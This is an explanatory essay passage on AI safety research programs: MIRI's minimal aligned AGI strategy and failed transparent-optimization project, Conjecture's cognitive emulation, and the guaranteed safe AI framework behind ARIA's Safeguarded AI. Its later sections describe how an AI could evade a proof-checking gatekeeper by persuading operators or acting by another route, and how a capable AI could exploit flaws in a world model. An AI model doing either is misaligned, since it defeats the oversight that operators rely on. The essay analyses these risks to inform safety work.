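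In December 2017, two years after Yudkowsky described KANSI designs, MIRI (2017) explained how it thought advanced AI was most likely to turn out well. It started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, asking what would most likely have made each step possible. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what future it wanted. Before that, somebody would have to end the period of acute risk, probably with technology that a task-directed AGI had helped to develop. That would require a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the abilities it needs for the task.

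*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety and keep its abilities to a minimum, because each extra ability takes more work to align and adds new ways to fail. The system should still fail safely if it turns out to be much smarter than the developers intended. Some readers had taken the proposal to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers could do a little safety work and then launch.

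A reader of that post asked whether a project could leave a known problem unsolved and run the system at too small a scale for the problem to appear. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this for its first AGI would probably be in a very bad position. It would be better for the system never to search for unwanted solutions than to search and fail for lack of hardware. Yudkowsky had expressed the same preference in *Limited AGI*.

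MIRI also expected a successful project to have a "strong white-boxed system understanding". The developers would know how the system breaks a problem into smaller ones, which part works on which problem, and how the parts interact. They could account for all of its most powerful computation, much as a security engineer can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses. They would also write down and check every assumption behind that account. Knowing the learning procedure falls far short of this standard, as do the partial accounts that researchers have since given of language models.

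The developers could then change the system only in ways that leave them able to fully explain it. This amounts to replacing the KANSI ban on self-modification with a filter that treats changes the same whether a person or the AI came up with them.

But the filter is also stricter than the ban, because it covers changes made by people. Engineers who retrained a network on new data without finding out what it had learned would break the rule, even though the network had not modified itself. Almost every update to a modern language model would fail for this reason. Checking also gets harder as the system grows, because the account has to cover how the parts work together. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact, and a hundred form 4,950.

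Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, treated limited self-modification as a result of transparency instead of a separate rule. He expected the makers of the first task-directed AGI to give up a lot of capability so that they could understand it, which would leave little room for the system to change itself. Even then, he thought, they would barely be able to stop it from creating an unaligned superintelligence inside itself or in its surroundings. Creating one in its surroundings would be an extreme version of the calculator problem.

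He also expected a period of at least a year when the AGI could not yet do its task safely but could destroy the world if anyone removed its safeguards and favored capability over transparency. The project would therefore need strict secrecy and a lead of at least a year, and he considered two years adequate. He thought that if the project's main ideas leaked, others might build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labor. He knew of no project meeting his requirements that researchers could join.

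MIRI was not planning to become that project. *Two clarifications* explains that the 2017 text described the steps MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI itself aimed to understand which kinds of design are easier to align, so that future developers could choose them. A year earlier, it had called such designs a small target among all possible AI systems, and thought developers would probably miss it unless they understood fairly well how their systems reasoned.

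### The research program of 2017 to 2020

MIRI started looking for such designs, and in 2017 it hoped to hire about ten more researchers over two years, most of them software engineers. Soares (2018) gave the main public description of the work in *2018 Update*. He wanted entirely new foundations for optimization, the search for whatever scores best by some measure, as an alternative to gradient descent. The new methods would have to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but people would be able to see how they worked. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI.

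The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks what kind of data each piece of a program accepts and produces. They often reasoned about the code using type theory, the field of logic behind those checks. This helps with one part of MIRI's 2017 standard, since the compiler rejects many mismatched pieces before the program runs. The compiler cannot show that the program will pursue the right goal unless someone has already found a way to express that goal in the code.

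Soares did not aim to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and he didn't expect the new algorithms to recognize pictures of cats any time soon. He judged the work by whether it made researchers less confused about alignment, and acknowledged that demonstrations were only weak evidence that it did. One by-product was a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about how an agent could justify trusting a successor it builds. He said a paper would follow eventually.

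MIRI kept most of the results private. Its policy was to publish only after an explicit decision, partly because it could not tell whether a better understanding of optimization would also help careless developers. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of knowledge that would not help them. A program using it stores a lower and an upper limit for each number instead of one approximate value. If a number is between 4 and 9, for example, its square root is between 2 and 3. This shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation faster. His example of knowledge that would help them was probability theory, which cannot recognize pictures by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning.

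In December 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but the concrete results as disappointing. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. The project was also moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work. Soares still had some hope in the theory.

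MIRI continued its older mathematical research, and by 2023 it had made policy and communications its priorities. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that in their personal view, an ambitious research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This may refer to a later effort than the program that began in 2017, since the dates do not quite match.

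The program never came close to competitive general ability, and nobody had expected it to by then. Its failure is only weak evidence that a transparent alternative to gradient descent is impossible. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team might succeed, but that team would have to repeat most of the work because so little is public. If the theory was wrong, more time would not have helped. MIRI was also small, spending slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020, so its effort was modest for such an ambitious goal. Still, a KANSI project needs its design to be ready before somebody else builds a decisive AI, and the people most committed to finding such a design had decided that this line of work probably would not produce one in time.

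### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up led by Connor Leahy, wanted to make AI understandable by making it reason more like a person. Its 2023 paper *Cognitive Emulation* proposes systems that are good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". This does not involve scanning anyone's brain. Each component could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its output matched what a person's reasoning would produce at that step and it had no hidden side effects. People could then follow the reasoning from one step to the next.

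Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is much of human intuition. Designers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they used it. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language that normally prevents certain dangerous memory errors but lets programmers mark a section of code "unsafe" when they need to bypass this protection. Reviewers then know which sections to check most carefully.

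This is a looser version of the known-algorithm condition, because it allows opaque parts if they are few and clearly marked. Conjecture also wanted to keep each system's abilities within roughly the human range, where people have long experience of what can go wrong. As a test, replacing the people in any arrangement with emulations should cause little change in how the arrangement behaves. Conjecture did not think human-like minds would stay safe through unlimited self-improvement. If a system improved itself well beyond the human range, people would therefore lose the main reason for trusting it.

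The proposal described the properties such a system should have, but not how to build one. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, several readers asked for a concrete research path, and one thought the proposal sounded like a wish. Another pointed out that dividing an AI into components does not automatically make it easier to understand. Somebody has to show that it does for a particular design. People are not very easy to interpret either.

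Another commenter doubted that the human range was a safe limit, since nobody knows how far it extends. Someone who looked inside Einstein's mind without knowing classical mechanics would not have understood what he was thinking. Emulations might also run much faster than people and in many copies. Even if each one were limited to the human range, a group of them could then do thousands of years of thinking in a short time.

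Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI would be slower than ordinary training. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and ordinary training to AlphaZero. Deep Blue needed a lot of specialized human work and was far weaker. One commenter thought Conjecture would have had to start seven years earlier to compete. Another replied that a rival to the Human Genome Project started nearly seven years late and finished at about the same time. But that rival caught up by using a different technology, whereas Conjecture expected its own method to be slower.

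By December 2024, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in Conjecture's plans, according to *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). The company had done some work on it, but the tools it had released belonged to the first two phases. One was Tactics, a platform for writing and running short programs that call language models. The other was CTAC, a programming language that its makers called an early proof of concept. They modeled it partly on Ltac, a language for writing mathematical proofs, which has a command that tries a step and undoes all its effects if it fails.

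The third phase was to combine many small programs without losing track of them. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. Later skills can reuse earlier ones, so Voyager gains abilities while the model's weights stay the same. People can read every program it writes. Its library began with sensible skills, such as making a chest, but later included clumsy ones with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

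Voyager is a fairly benign case of the calculator problem, because it builds its tools where supervisors can see them. Leahy and Alfour wanted people to be able to step in before and while a program runs, and to study a record of what it did afterwards. But a library of readable programs can still become too disorganized to understand as a whole, and Voyager's was starting to. GPT-4 also decided which programs to write, and nobody fully understands how it makes such decisions.

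The fourth phase was meant to deal with the model itself. Leahy and Alfour proposed "Empty Language Models", which would learn general patterns but no facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model had concluded from each, and undo any change that had unwanted effects. Such a model would resemble the nearly empty learner that Drexler had suggested in 2015, except that developers would build it empty instead of compressing a finished AI. Conjecture could not afford to train one, so it worked on adding knowledge to existing models instead, although it thought that working out everything those models already contained was hopeless. It reported significant progress without publishing results that outsiders could check.

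On its website, Conjecture describes cognitive emulation as building AI from components and using language models sparingly. The three newest articles on its home page date from December 2024, and two are tutorials for making a text game and a simple web app with Tactics. The company does not appear to have released a system that fits its 2023 description. Its tools have general ability only because they call ordinary language models, which contain a lot of Magic.

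Cognitive emulation has therefore not had a real test. Conjecture expected the method to be slower, and its experience supports this and suggests that the method would also be expensive, but doesn't show that human-like reasoning can't be built from understood parts. The earlier history of AI is more discouraging, as one commenter noted, because researchers spent decades trying to write intelligent programs by hand and had much less success than those who later trained large networks.

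### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, do not require anyone to understand how an AI thinks. They want a proof that its behavior will be safe. Their framework has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
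- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can allow for a small risk. In a simple form, it is

*P*(violation | *π*, *w*) ≤ *ε* for every *w* in *W*,

where *π* is the AI's plan or way of choosing actions, *W* is the set of descriptions of the world that people consider possible, and *ε* is the largest acceptable probability of breaking the specification.

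For example, suppose that an opaque neural network controls a pump that fills a water tank. According to the world model, people use between 2 and 5 liters a minute. The specification requires the tank to hold between 10 and 100 liters at all times. If it holds *h* liters and the network adds *u* liters in the next minute, the verifier checks that

*h* + *u* − 2 ≤ 100 and *h* + *u* − 5 ≥ 10.

At 97 liters, the network may add at most 5 liters, and at 12 liters it must add at least 3. If the network's choice passes both tests at every permitted level, the tank will be within its limits at the end of the minute and, by the same reasoning, at the end of every later minute. Proving this doesn't require knowing how the network chose the number.

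Under this approach, people don't have to understand the AI's algorithms, but they do have to understand the other components. Such a proof may also be much easier to obtain than one about a network's internal workings, because the verifier can check a finished plan or a short program that the network has written. The ban on self-improvement also matters less, because if the AI rewrites itself, its next plan still has to pass the same test.

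However, the proof covers only the actions that the verifier checks. An AI could bypass the verifier if it could persuade its operators to ignore a failed proof or reach the pump by another route. A project would still have to contain the AI while the AI worked on a plan, and the AI might still be dangerous if it understood people too well. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie was an attempt to limit an AI's understanding of people.

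### The Safeguarded AI program and the problem of world models

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI program to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning and a co-author of the 2024 paper, joined as scientific director that August. The plan was for AI to help experts write world models and specifications in a formal language. Another AI would then look for a solution to a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would let the solution through only if it came with a valid proof.

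The most common objection is that nobody can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols, not directly to the physical world. Many of the most serious threats involve systems that are too complicated to model, such as the effect of a new molecule on the human body. Even with a perfect model of biology, nobody could measure the state of a person's body precisely enough to use it. The water tank is a simpler example. If a pipe bursts and drains 10 liters a minute, the tank may run dry even though the proof is still valid.

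Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that world models would be difficult and proposed several ways to make them manageable. A model needs only enough detail for the task, and it can use a range of possibilities where people are unsure, as the tank model does for water use. AI could write much of the model in a form that experts can read and correct. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system if the two differ. In the tank, it would detect an unusually fast fall in the water level and might open an emergency supply.

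These answers work well for a tank or an electricity grid, where engineers already have reliable models and a backup can usually act in time, but they are weaker for new science. A monitor would be of little use if the first sign of a mistake was the irreversible release of a self-copying machine. And if an AI writes a model too large for experts to check properly, people will again depend on work they don't understand.

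A capable AI would also tend to find gaps in a world model, as Eurisko found loopholes in the rules of its war game. While searching for plans that satisfy a safety specification, it might exploit a flaw in the model even without any wish to deceive, and its plan would still come with a valid proof.

ARIA appears to have changed the program in late 2025. It had planned to give £18 million to a new organization to develop the specialized AI. It seems to have dropped this plan because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly, and to have put more emphasis on the mathematical tools. If so, the program in 2026 is mainly developing ways to check the work of AI that other people build. It has not produced a general AI with competitive ability.

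That change fits the approach better than it would fit a KANSI project. Guaranteed safe AI can use the strongest model available, while a project that trained only readable networks would have to give up some of the model's capability. However, guaranteed safe AI requires time to write world models and find proofs, and it cannot safely use plans that nobody can verify. Language models may reduce the time needed by helping with the mathematics. The restriction on plans could remain a large drawback for the kind of task Yudkowsky had in mind, because a pivotal act would probably involve new technology or the reactions of other people and governments, and nobody has a reliable formal model of either.
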